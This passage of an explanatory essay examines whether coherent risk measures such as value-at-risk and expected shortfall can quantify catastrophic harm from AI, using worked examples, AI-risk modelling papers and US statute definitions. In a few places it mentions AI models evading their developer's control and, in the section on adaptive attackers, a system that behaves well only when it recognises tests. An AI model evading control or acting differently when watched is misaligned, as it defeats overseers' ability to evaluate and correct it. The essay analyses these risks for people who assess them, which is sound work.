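# Can coherent risk measures be applied to catastrophic harm from AI systems, and what does subadditivity require?

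## What is a coherent risk measure?

A coherent risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number and satisfies four axioms: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), a finance paper, proposed these axioms as desirable properties for any measure of risk and used them to assess existing methods, including the rules of exchanges and securities regulators. Subadditivity requires that the risk of two losses added together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk, the method that nearly all banks had adopted, sometimes violates this requirement. Limiting catastrophic harm from AI systems also involves adding up rare and very large losses from several sources, which raises the question of whether the axioms would help there too.

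### From a loss distribution to one number

A bank cannot know today what its portfolio will lose over the next ten days. At best it can describe the possible losses and estimate how likely each one is, which gives it a loss distribution. Mathematically, the loss is a random variable X, which takes one value in each possible state of the world. Positive values are harm and negative values are gains. (Many finance papers count profits as positive instead, which reverses the signs in their formulas.) If X and Y are two losses, X + Y is the total loss in each state of the world to someone who bears both.

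For a probability u between 0 and 1, the u-quantile of X, written q(u), is the smallest amount x for which the probability of losing x or less is at least u. If a thousand equally likely losses are ranked from mildest to worst, the 0.95-quantile is the 950th loss.

A whole distribution is awkward to act on, because people who manage risk need a single figure that they can compare with another. A supervisor has to tell a bank how much capital to hold, meaning how much of the owners' money must be available to absorb losses before depositors suffer. An insurer has to hold enough to pay its claims in a bad year, and a head of trading has to give each desk a limit. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, base the theory on capital requirements. They first specify which positions are acceptable, then define the risk of a position as the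 smallest sum of money that the holder must add to make it acceptable. Different definitions of "acceptable" lead to different risk measures.

Value-at-risk (VaR) comes from the simplest such notion. A position is acceptable if the probability of a shortfall is no more than, say, 5%. The VaR of X at level τ is the loss that X does not exceed with probability τ, which is the τ-quantile:

VaR(X) = q(τ)

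If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of 10 million at the 95% level, its loss stays at or below 10 million with a probability of 95%. Nothing follows about the other 5%. Expected shortfall (ES) fills that gap. It is the average loss in the worst 1−τ share of cases:

ES(X) = 1/(1−τ) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from τ to 1

In the row of a thousand outcomes, ES at the 95% level is the average of the last fifty. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases. They find it strange that risk managers ask about the minimum so much more often, and it is hard to disagree, because VaR would not change if every loss beyond the threshold became a thousand times larger.

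### The four axioms

A coherent risk measure ρ satisfies the following conditions for any losses X and Y, any fixed amount of money c and any non-negative number λ.

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every state of the world, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A portfolio that never loses more than another should not need more capital.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. A certain extra loss of c calls for c more in capital, and c in cash lowers the requirement by c. This is what makes the output an amount of money. With c = −ρ(X) the axiom gives ρ(X − ρ(X)) = 0, so capital equal to the measured risk brings the remaining risk to exactly zero.
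- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X). Twice the same position needs twice the capital. It also means that a switch from dollars to cents changes the number and nothing else.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Holding two positions together should need no more capital than holding them apart, because a bad outcome for one often meets a tolerable outcome for the other.

Acerbi and Tasche give a supervisor's reason for requiring subadditivity. Suppose each branch of a bank holds capital according to its own risk, and the supervisor wants to conclude that the bank as a whole has enough. That conclusion is safe if the risk measure is subadditive. If it isn't, the risk of the whole bank may be far larger than the total capital its branches hold. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, adds that a large firm would then have a perverse incentive to split in two, because it could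 lower its capital requirement without changing what it owns.

Subadditivity allows a merged firm to hold less capital than the two firms held separately. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues point out in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that this can increase the losses that the capital fails to cover, and they would add a condition to protect against it. Positive homogeneity implies that a position that is acceptable at one size is acceptable at a million times that size, which Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. For example, a bank that can sell a small block of a company's shares at the market price can't sell half the company at that price.

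Whether a risk measure must satisfy all the axioms is therefore partly a matter of taste. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call anything that violates them a "risk measure", and compare measuring risk with VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer. Föllmer and Weber find coherence "less compelling" than convexity, a weaker property discussed below. Neither pair disputes monotonicity or translation invariance, and VaR satisfies both, as well as positive homogeneity.

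### How value-at-risk fails

Two loans to unrelated borrowers, for example, might have independent losses X and Y, each equal to 100 with a probability of 4% and 0 otherwise.

At the 95% level, the VaR of X is 0, because X is 0 with a probability of 96%. The same is true of Y. Both borrowers repay with a probability of 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, exactly one defaults with a probability of 7.68%, and both default with a probability of 0.16%. Since the probability that X + Y is 0 is only 92.16%, the VaR of X + Y is 100, so the two positions together need 100 in capital even though neither needs any on its own.

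ES is subadditive here. The worst 5% of cases for X consist of the 4% in which the loss is 100 and another 1% in which it is 0, so the ES of X is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For the sum, the worst 5% consist of the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100, so the ES is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2. This is less than the two separate ES values combined, 80 + 80 = 160, and the difference is the benefit of lending to two borrowers instead of one.

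It is instructive to vary the dependence between the two loans while each keeps its 4%.

| How the two defaults relate | VaR of the sum, 95% | ES of the sum, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 0 | 160 |
| They are independent | 100 | 103.2 |
| They never happen together | 100 | 100 |

ES ranks the first arrangement as the riskiest and the last as the safest, as it should. VaR reverses that order. The bank that has in effect made one double-sized loan has a VaR of zero, so diversifying could only increase its measured risk.

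The example generalizes. Föllmer and Weber take any two events that each have a probability below the tolerated level, but where the probability that at least one occurs is above it. A loss that occurs only in one of these events doesn't raise VaR, but the sum of the two losses does. Subadditivity can also fail for continuous losses. Tasche gives an example of two independent, continuously distributed losses that each have a VaR of 98 at the 99% level, while their sum has a VaR of about 203. (Those losses have such heavy tails that their mean is infinite.) If all the losses in a portfolio are jointly normal, however, VaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Standard deviations are subadditive, so VaR at any level above 50% is too. A bank that models all its losses as jointly normal will therefore never see the problem, which arises with rare, lumpy losses like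 defaults.

The definition of ES needs some care when losses are lumpy. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the international Basel standards for banks, describes ES as the average of the potential losses that exceed VaR. For a continuous distribution, this equals the average over the worst 5% of cases. For loan X, the only loss above the VaR of 0 is 100, so the BIS description gives 100, while ES is 80. Another common variant averages all losses at or above VaR. For X, that includes every case, so the result is 4. This variant is not subadditive, since it gives 4 for each loan but about 102 for the two together. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) resolves this confusion with a definition that includes just enough of the cases at the threshold to make up the 5%, as the calculation above did, and proves that ES defined this way is coherent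 for any distribution. ES also changes smoothly with the chosen level. If the bank moves from 95% to 97%, the VaR of one loan jumps from 0 to 100, while its ES rises gradually from 80 to 100.

A sample shows why ES is subadditive. Suppose we record a thousand joint outcomes of X and Y and pick out the fifty in which X + Y was largest. The X-losses in those fifty cases cannot total more than the fifty largest X-losses on record, and likewise for Y. So the average of X + Y over those cases cannot exceed the average of the fifty largest X-losses plus the average of the fifty largest Y-losses.

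Regulators use both measures. The Basel standard, as set out by BIS, requires banks that calculate market risk with their own models to compute ES daily at the 97.5% level. The Swiss Solvency Test for insurers also uses ES. The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use VaR at the 99.5% level over one year. VaR still has defenders, who reasonably argue that its estimates hardly react to data in the extreme tail, so a few odd observations can't throw them off. ES estimates do react to those observations because ES is designed to reflect the size of losses in the tail.

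### Spectral measures and losses that move together

ES gives equal weight to all outcomes in the tail and none to the rest. There is no obvious need to draw the line so sharply, and Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, asked which other weightings are coherent. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the loss:

M(X) = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

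The weights φ must meet three conditions: they are never negative, they integrate to 1, and they never fall as u rises, so a worse outcome always gets at least as much weight as a milder one. ES is the special case in which φ is 0 below τ and 1/(1−τ) above it. VaR violates the third condition because it puts all its weight on u = τ and none on worse outcomes.

Acerbi proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It is easy to see why two of them are necessary. If some range of quantiles had a negative weight, making the losses there worse would lower the measured risk, violating monotonicity. If the weights did not sum to 1, adding a guaranteed loss of c would not raise the measured risk by c, violating translation invariance.

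Subadditivity requires the third condition, that the weights do not fall as losses get worse. In two neighbouring slices of the distribution with equal probability, we can arrange X and Y so that the worse result of one coincides with the milder result of the other. Compared with adding the separate quantiles, diversification then shifts some loss from the worse slice of the sum to the milder one. If the milder slice carried the greater weight, this shift would push the measured risk of the sum above the total of the two separate risks, violating subadditivity.

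With the weights φ(u) = 2u, for instance, each of the two independent loans above has a measured risk of 7.84. Together they have a measured risk of about 15.39, slightly less than the sum of their separate risks, 15.68. These numbers are far smaller than the ES figures because the weights also count the many cases with no loss. The user chooses the weights, which Acerbi regards as expressing the user's risk aversion. The conditions don't guarantee a sensible choice. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, examined weights derived from standard utility functions and found one family that meets every condition but puts less weight on the worst losses as the user becomes more risk-averse.

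Spectral measures have another property in common, which concerns the first row of the table. Two losses are comonotonic if they always rise and fall together. Ghossoub, Hall and Saunders (2020), in *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions*, state it for any two states of the world, s and t:

(X(s) − X(t)) × (Y(s) − Y(t)) ≥ 0

Two losses X and Y are comonotonic if, whenever X is larger in state s than in state t, Y is not smaller in s than in t. Typically both depend on one underlying quantity, as when two insurers cover houses on the same stretch of coast and both insurers' claims grow with the height of the flood. The losses need not be equal or even proportional. Each quantile of their sum is the sum of their quantiles, because their worst cases fall in the same state, as do their second-worst cases, and so on. Every spectral measure is therefore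 exactly additive for comonotonic losses, so ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y), and combining them brings no diversification benefit. For example, the two loans that always default together each have an ES of 80 and a combined ES of 160.

Tasche uses this to bound the ES of a total when an analyst knows the distribution of each of two losses but not how they depend on each other. The sum of the two separate ES figures is the smallest safe upper bound, because comonotonic losses reach it. No similarly easy bound exists for VaR. Tasche also shows that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, the spectral ones are exactly those that are additive for comonotonic losses (counting the maximum possible loss as a limiting case). ES is the smallest coherent measure depending only on the distribution that never falls below VaR at the same level, so a bank that switches from VaR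 to ES keeps at least as much protection against insolvency.

### Convex measures

The objection to positive homogeneity led several mathematicians around 2000 to a weaker set of axioms. A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and translation invariance and replaces the other two axioms with a single condition, for any λ between 0 and 1:

ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1−λ)ρ(Y)

Here the bank puts a share λ of its money in one position and the rest in another, and the risk of the mixture is at most the weighted average of the two risks. Diversification is still never penalized, but risk no longer has to grow in proportion to size. If a position of zero has zero risk, the condition implies that ρ(λX) is at least λρ(X) for any λ above 1, so doubling a position may more than double its risk, as in the case of the shareholder who owns half the company.

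Every coherent measure is convex. In the other direction, a convex measure that is also positively homogeneous is subadditive, because

ρ(X + Y) = 2ρ(½X + ½Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Without homogeneity, the first step fails, and subadditivity is no longer guaranteed. The best-known convex measure that is not coherent is the entropic risk measure, which averages an exponential function of the loss. A convex measure can assign two copies of the same position more than twice the risk of one, so a supervisor who uses such a measure can't assume that the total risk is at most the sum of the branches' risks. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one thinks large concentrations should be treated as disproportionately risky.

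### The worst case over a set of probabilities

So far probabilities have come first and the risk measure second. The axioms themselves don't mention probability at all, and a theorem shows where it enters. Under mild continuity conditions, which always hold if the number of possible states is finite, every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q(X) over all Q in a set 𝒬

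where each Q is a probability distribution over the states of the world and E_Q(X) is the expected loss if Q is true. This is the dual representation. A coherent measure amounts to a panel of probability models, and the measured risk is the expected loss according to the most pessimistic member. Conversely, any such panel defines a coherent measure. Artzner and colleagues had this in mind when they stressed how widely scenario-based methods apply. A convex measure has the same form with a penalty that depends on Q, so that E_Q(X) − penalty(Q) takes the place of E_Q(X) and the less plausible models count for less.

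Subadditivity follows in two lines. For every Q in the set,

E_Q(X + Y) = E_Q(X) + E_Q(Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

and since this holds for every Q, it holds for the one that makes the left-hand side largest, which is ρ(X + Y).

The proof uses nothing about X and Y except that they are added. The inequality holds because the left side uses a single Q for both losses, while the right side uses the worst Q for each. The representation also requires no agreed probability model. Föllmer and Weber see it as a way to treat what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the right probabilities or there may not be any. Someone who can name only three rival models can still take the worst of the three expected losses, and this risk measure satisfies all four axioms.

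For ES, the panel 𝒬 contains every distribution that makes no event more than 1/(1−τ) times as likely as it is under P, the bank's best estimate of the probabilities. At the 95% level this factor is 20. For one loan from the example, the worst permitted Q raises the probability of default from 4% to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 80. For the two independent loans together, it raises the probability of a double default from 0.16% to 3.2% and puts the remaining 96.8% on a single default. The expected loss is then 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2. Both results match the earlier figures. No permitted Q can give each loan an 80% probability of default, because both loans would then default together at least 60% of the time and the limit on that is 3.2%, so the ES of the pair is less than 160, the sum of the separate figures.

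The same description yields a formula for the simplest kind of catastrophe, an all-or-nothing event. Suppose a loss of size θ occurs with probability p, and otherwise the loss is zero. Under any Q the expected loss is θ times the probability that Q gives to the event. That probability can be at most p/(1−τ), by the rule for ES, and at most 1, because it is a probability. The worst permitted Q reaches whichever limit is lower. Hence

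ES = θ × min(1, p/(1−τ))

If p is larger than 1−τ, ES is θ, whatever the exact value of p. If p is smaller than 1−τ, ES is the expected loss, θp, multiplied by a constant, so an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes ES ten times too low. VaR is θ in the first case and 0 in the second.

A loss of one million with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an expected loss of 100. At the 97.5% level that Basel prescribes, expected shortfall (ES) is 40 times the expected loss, or 4,000. At the 99.99% level, ES is the full million. For a single very rare event, the choice of level can therefore matter as much as anything in the axioms, which don't specify it.

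## Can harm from advanced AI be described as a loss distribution?

Harm from advanced AI can be described as a loss distribution, but only after someone has settled several questions that a bank rarely has to think about. A bank's trading loss over ten days is the fall in the market value of what it owns, which its accounts already record in one currency. Harm from an AI system has no such record. The loss from a system is a random variable only if it has exactly one value in every possible state of the world. Defining that value requires deciding which outcomes count, over what period, in what unit, compared with what, and how much of the harm to attribute to the system if it also had other causes.

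### One blackout, several distributions

Suppose intruders use an AI model to break into the office network of a regional electricity company. They move from there to the computers that control its substations and cut off a city's power for several days in winter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine AI-assisted cyberattacks, including attacks of this type. The following numbers are invented. The probability of a successful attack in a given year is 3%, or 1% if the intruders have no AI. A successful attack destroys equipment worth $0.4 billion, costs local businesses $2 billion in lost output and kills 60 people.

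| How the loss is defined | Chance of a loss | Loss per attack | ES, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and lost output, one year | 3% | $2.4 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Equipment only, one year | 3% | $0.4 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Equipment and lost output, ten years | 26% | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Deaths, one year | 3% | 60 deaths | 36 deaths |
| Extra loss compared with no AI, one year | 2% | $2.4 billion | $0.96 billion |
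| Half the loss attributed to the AI model, one year | 3% | $1.2 billion | $0.72 billion |

The attack is the same in every row, yet its expected shortfall (ES) in dollars varies by a factor of more than 17.

The first two rows differ only in whether lost output counts, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding consequences. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes first-order effects from second-order ones, such as political instability after automation causes mass unemployment, and notes that the literature often neglects second-order effects. A long blackout might lead to looting or bankrupt an insurer. Including each further consequence lengthens the tail and makes it harder to estimate.

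The ten-year row assumes at most one attack a year, with each year independent. The probability of at least one attack is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level rises from zero to $2.4 billion, and ES rises above that because there is a 3.5% chance of two or more attacks. Keeping the annual probability at 3% is a bold assumption over a decade in which the intruders' AI will keep changing.

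The choice of unit determines which cases make up the tail, as well as the scale of the answer. A summer attack on an industrial district might cost $5 billion and kill two people, which is worse than the winter blackout in dollars but far milder in deaths. Some harms may have no defensible common unit, but Murray and colleagues convert all harm to US dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill.

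The row for extra loss subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway. It assumes that every attack that succeeds without AI would also succeed with it. An analyst might instead compute ES for the world with AI and for the world without it, and subtract one from the other. At the 95% level the two methods agree. At the 99% level, the worst 1% of cases consist entirely of blackouts in both worlds, so the subtraction gives zero, even though AI has tripled the probability of an attack. The ES of the extra loss is the full $2.4 billion. Subadditivity accounts for the direction of this gap. The loss with AI equals the loss without it plus the extra loss, so

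ρ(with AI) ≤ ρ(without AI) + ρ(extra loss)

and the difference between the two risks can never exceed the risk of the difference. The extra loss can also be negative, in states of the world where AI prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

Attribution is the most awkward of the five. The blackout had several causes besides the AI model: the intruders, unpatched software, and perhaps a company that kept no spare transformers. Suppose the intruders used two AI models, either of which would have been enough on its own. If a model is assigned only the harm that would not have happened without it, neither model is assigned any. If every contributor is assigned the whole loss, each model's share is $2.4 billion, and the two together are assigned twice the actual damage. Splitting the loss equally avoids both results but is arbitrary. Anyone who wants to add up the losses of several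 systems needs a rule under which the shares sum to the harm that occurred.

### Thresholds in law

Two American states have written their own answers into statute. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the AI-law archive AGORA reproduces its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

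- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, and the wording in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's almost word for word. An amendment replaced the act's earlier term for severe harm with "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

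These definitions settle most of the five questions. They measure deaths and serious injuries in one unit and property damage in another, and either can qualify. They require a single incident instead of setting a time horizon, so four separate blackouts with 20 deaths each would not qualify. For the baseline, both laws exclude information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. For attribution, a material contribution is enough, which in effect attributes the whole incident to every model that contributed. That works well for deciding who has to disclose a risk, but a regulator who added up the results would count the same harm more than once.

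The invented blackout would probably fall outside the definition in these laws, because human intruders direct the attack. Its 60 deaths do exceed the threshold, although its equipment damage is below $1 billion and lost output is arguably not property damage. It would qualify if the model had carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight.

Neither statute defines a loss distribution. Each describes an event that equals 1 if an incident crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise, so 51 deaths and five million deaths are treated the same. Neither gives a number for how probable the event must be to count as "material". Other sources use different thresholds. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. In insurance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the term starts at roughly hundreds of millions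 of dollars, and private insurers can bear catastrophes up to the low tens of billions, though with strain. With a full loss distribution, people wouldn't need to agree on a threshold, since each could find the probability of exceeding their own.

### Expected harm and loss curves

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, keep the size of the harm and define AI risk as its expected magnitude:

R = E(L) = ∫ L(ω) p(ω) dω

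Here ω is an outcome of the system's interaction with its environment, L(ω) is the harm in that outcome and p(ω) is the outcome's probability density. Since p depends on where and how people use the system, R is not a property of the model alone.

The expected value satisfies all four axioms, with subadditivity holding as an equality, but it gives the tail no special weight. A guaranteed loss of $100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million have the same R. Banerjee and Raju also assume that L has a finite mean and is never negative, so L cannot represent harm that the system prevents. Their definition presupposes a loss distribution but does not supply one. CENTRY is a design for a monitoring system that observes neither L nor p. It infers hidden risk states for a system's data, hardware and models from the system's behaviour, and people can interpret its ratings only after someone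 has calibrated what counts as harm in the relevant field.

Scenario models come closer to a loss distribution. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend tracing each causal path from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating the harm's likelihood and severity. They insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a score on a capability test is only an input to the calculation. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive and each has a probability and a loss, they form a loss distribution. Adding up their probabilities from the largest loss downwards gives the chance of losing at least any given amount. However, a scenario nobody thought of is in effect given a probability of zero. Touzet and colleagues also criticize published attempts to quantify risk, which they say tend to overlook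 how the probabilities of different events depend on each other.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, quantify such scenarios. They estimate expected annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. Experts estimate each factor, with a range around it, for an AI system of a given ability, represented by the hardest task it can solve on a hacking benchmark. Nine human experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five different cybersecurity experts. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from these ranges and multiplies the values.

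With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve the benchmarks' hardest tasks probably could. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems wise given that gap.

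Their output for each scenario is a curve showing how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, not a distribution of the annual loss itself. If all the experts agreed that a $10 billion attack has a probability of 1% a year, the curve would shrink to a spike at $100 million, even though the loss in any year would be either zero or $10 billion. The ES of the actual annual loss at the 95% level would be $2 billion, or 20 times the value at the spike. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also ends with a distribution over "the overall risk". To get a loss distribution, a modeller would have to simulate individual years. For each year, they would draw one expert's values for the factors, then the number of successful attacks, then the damage from each attack, and add up the damage. The four factors contain much of the information this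 requires, but the modeller would also need to know how much the damage varies from one attack to the next.

### Three factors that rise together

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, do simulate individual losses. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, and they start from the formula that banks use for bad loans: the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. Their subject is AI agents, which are models that take actions such as moving money or editing records. For one episode of an agent's work, such as a session with a customer, they propose

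expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × reach

If the agent has a probability h of doing something harmful at each step, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h = 0.4% and 12 steps, the formula gives 4.7%. With 24 steps it gives 9.2%, slightly less than double, so the increase with T is slightly slower than linear, not faster as Nagaraj and Lee describe it. They are still right that an agent becomes riskier the longer it works without review.

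Severity is the size of the damage times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the probability that someone detects the harm in time and can then repair it. Reach, or "blast radius", is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that the action can affect, including any that an attacker could get at through normally unused permissions. In the blackout, severity would be low if engineers could reconnect the substations within minutes and high if the transformers had burned out. Reach would depend on how many substations shared the same control software.

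Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the average harm if the factors are independent, but can understate it if they rise together. Suppose all three equal 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half. Each averages 2, so the product of the averages is 8. The actual harm is 1 on half the days and 27 on the rest, which averages 14. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents face this problem because a single attack can affect all three factors by making harmful actions more likely, suppressing the logs that would reveal them, and gaining access to more systems.

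The simulation runs a customer operations agent through 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each. An attack occurs in 3% of episodes. During an attack, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage falls from 85% to 25%, and reach grows by a factor of 2.5. By the formula above, the probability of at least one harmful action in an episode rises from 4.7% to 91%. A few harmful actions are irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000, and these are more common during attacks.

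| Financial loss per episode, without safeguards | Amount | Multiple of true expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the separate averages | $838 | 0.47 |
| True expected loss | $1,775 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | $16,764 | 9.4 |
| 99.9% quantile | $373,084 | 210 |

The true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages. An analyst can avoid this error by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by the average of severity × reach in the episodes where one occurs, which gives the exact mean. But even the exact mean is a poor guide to the tail, since one episode in a thousand loses at least 210 times as much. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. The 99% ES is about $166,000, almost ten times the 99% VaR. The worst 1% of episodes therefore contribute about $1,660 of the $1,775 expected loss, or roughly 94%.

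Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are illustrative, so the multiples of 2.1 and 210 are not estimates for any actual system. They call calibration to a real deployment the central open problem. But whenever three non-negative factors all tend to be high in the same episodes, the product of their averages underestimates the average of their product. Murray and colleagues use expert estimates instead of invented inputs, but they produce a curve of averages rather than a full loss curve like Nagaraj and Lee's.

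### When attackers respond to the measurement

Unlike a flood, an attacker may study the defences and adapt to them. Suppose the electricity company finds that its five largest substations account for most of its ES and protects them. If intruders then switch to smaller ones, the distribution that the company measured no longer describes its losses. On this view, harm from AI has no fixed distribution, so a risk measure cannot be applied to it.

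This objection has a good deal of support. Nagaraj and Lee contrast the economic conditions that drive loan defaults, which do not react to a bank's precautions, with attackers who optimize against whatever controls are in place. Past attacks therefore put no bound on future ones. In their model of an attacker with a fixed amount of effort, better detection diverts that effort towards irreversible harm. The AI system may react too, since it may behave differently in tests than in use if it can tell when it is being tested. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. They expect modellers will have to keep revising and replacing models like theirs.

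Insurers have long faced a version of this problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists classical conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are random, that their probability and severity can be assessed, that they are independent, and that the largest possible loss is bounded. Losses from a deliberate attack are hard to treat as random and, if the attack hits many victims at once, hard to treat as independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will always struggle to price the criminal misuse of AI.

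A loss distribution can still be conditional on a stated policy. A policy m specifies the safeguards, who has access to the system, and how its operators monitor and test it. Attackers will respond to m, perhaps unpredictably, and their responses together with chance produce a loss X(m). A different policy produces a different loss, which the axioms allow. The company would then compare ρ(X(m)) across the policies it could adopt, accounting for how attackers would adapt to each, instead of looking for one distribution that holds under all of them. Murray and colleagues already condition their estimates this way by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system of a stated ability, which amounts to a policy with no effective safeguards.

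Nagaraj and Lee also allow for not knowing what the attacker will do. For each policy they consider a set of attacker models Q and take

the largest value of E_Q(harm under m) − α(Q)

This has the form of a convex risk measure, except that the penalty α(Q) reflects the effort, skill and risk of detection involved in bringing Q about, rather than how implausible Q is. The defender chooses a policy first, and the attacker then looks for the most harm at the smallest penalty. In the paper's simulation, a moderate increase in everything the attacker controls raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each of the preset limits. A large increase in only the correlation between attacks did not push harm past any limit, because the limits applied to single episodes and not to a whole fleet of agents.

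The reply seems right about whether a distribution exists. The objection is stronger as a claim about what anyone can know, because data collected under one policy may be a poor guide to losses under another. If a system recognizes tests and behaves well in them, its test results don't measure how it behaves in deployment.

Conditioning on a policy also limits which losses it makes sense to add. The policy has to specify which other AI systems are running, because a second system may change how attackers use the first. If X is the harm with only the first system running and Y is the harm with only the second, X + Y may not equal the harm when both run. Subadditivity still bounds the risk of X + Y, but that may not bound the risk of running both systems.

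## Do the axioms still make sense when the loss is lives and irreversible damage?

In banking, an axiom such as translation invariance can be both arithmetic and a rule about money. It requires a guaranteed extra loss of m to raise the measured risk by m, which also means that m of capital cancels m of loss. When the loss is deaths or stolen medical records, the arithmetic may still hold, but no reserve can cancel the loss.

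Some robotics researchers think the axioms suit robots as well as banks. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that lets an owner deploy a robot only after depositing enough money to cover the costs it might cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. The four axioms then become rules about deposits, and two further conditions leave only the spectral measures. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot whose risk measure breaks some of these conditions can behave unreasonably and unsafely. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, cite this argument when they use spectral measures to steer simulated vehicles around obstacles.

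Majumdar and Pavone, however, begin with an axiom numbered zero, which requires all costs to be expressed in money. This requirement suits repair bills and compensation for ordinary accidents. The three axioms below depend on it to very different degrees.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity still makes sense when the loss is lives, because it doesn't depend on money or a reserve. It requires that if one system never kills more people than another in any state of the world, its measured risk should not be higher. Popular measures violate this, and Majumdar and Pavone's example is the mean plus the variance, which is common in robotics. Suppose one controller has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely states, and another has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same states. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A robot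 that minimizes this measure would therefore choose the worse controller.

A criterion for deadly accidents has the same flaw. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe a rule that treats a hazard as intolerable if the expected number of deaths plus *k* standard deviations exceeds a threshold, where *k* is greater than 1. An accident that is certain to kill 100 people scores 100. An accident that has a 90% chance of killing 100 people, and otherwise kills nobody, has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so it scores more than 120. With a threshold of 110, a regulator would permit the certain disaster and forbid the one that might not happen, so the axiom rules out a serious mistake in a case where the loss is lives.

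Monotonicity can rank fewer cases when harm is measured in several units. In the earlier blackout example, the summer attack caused greater financial losses but the winter attack killed more people, so monotonicity cannot rank them without an exchange rate between dollars and deaths.

### Translation invariance and the missing reserve

The hypothetical winter blackout had an expected shortfall (ES) of 36 deaths. If the same system were also certain to cause 10 other deaths, its ES would be 46. This arithmetic is valid even though the losses are not measured in money.

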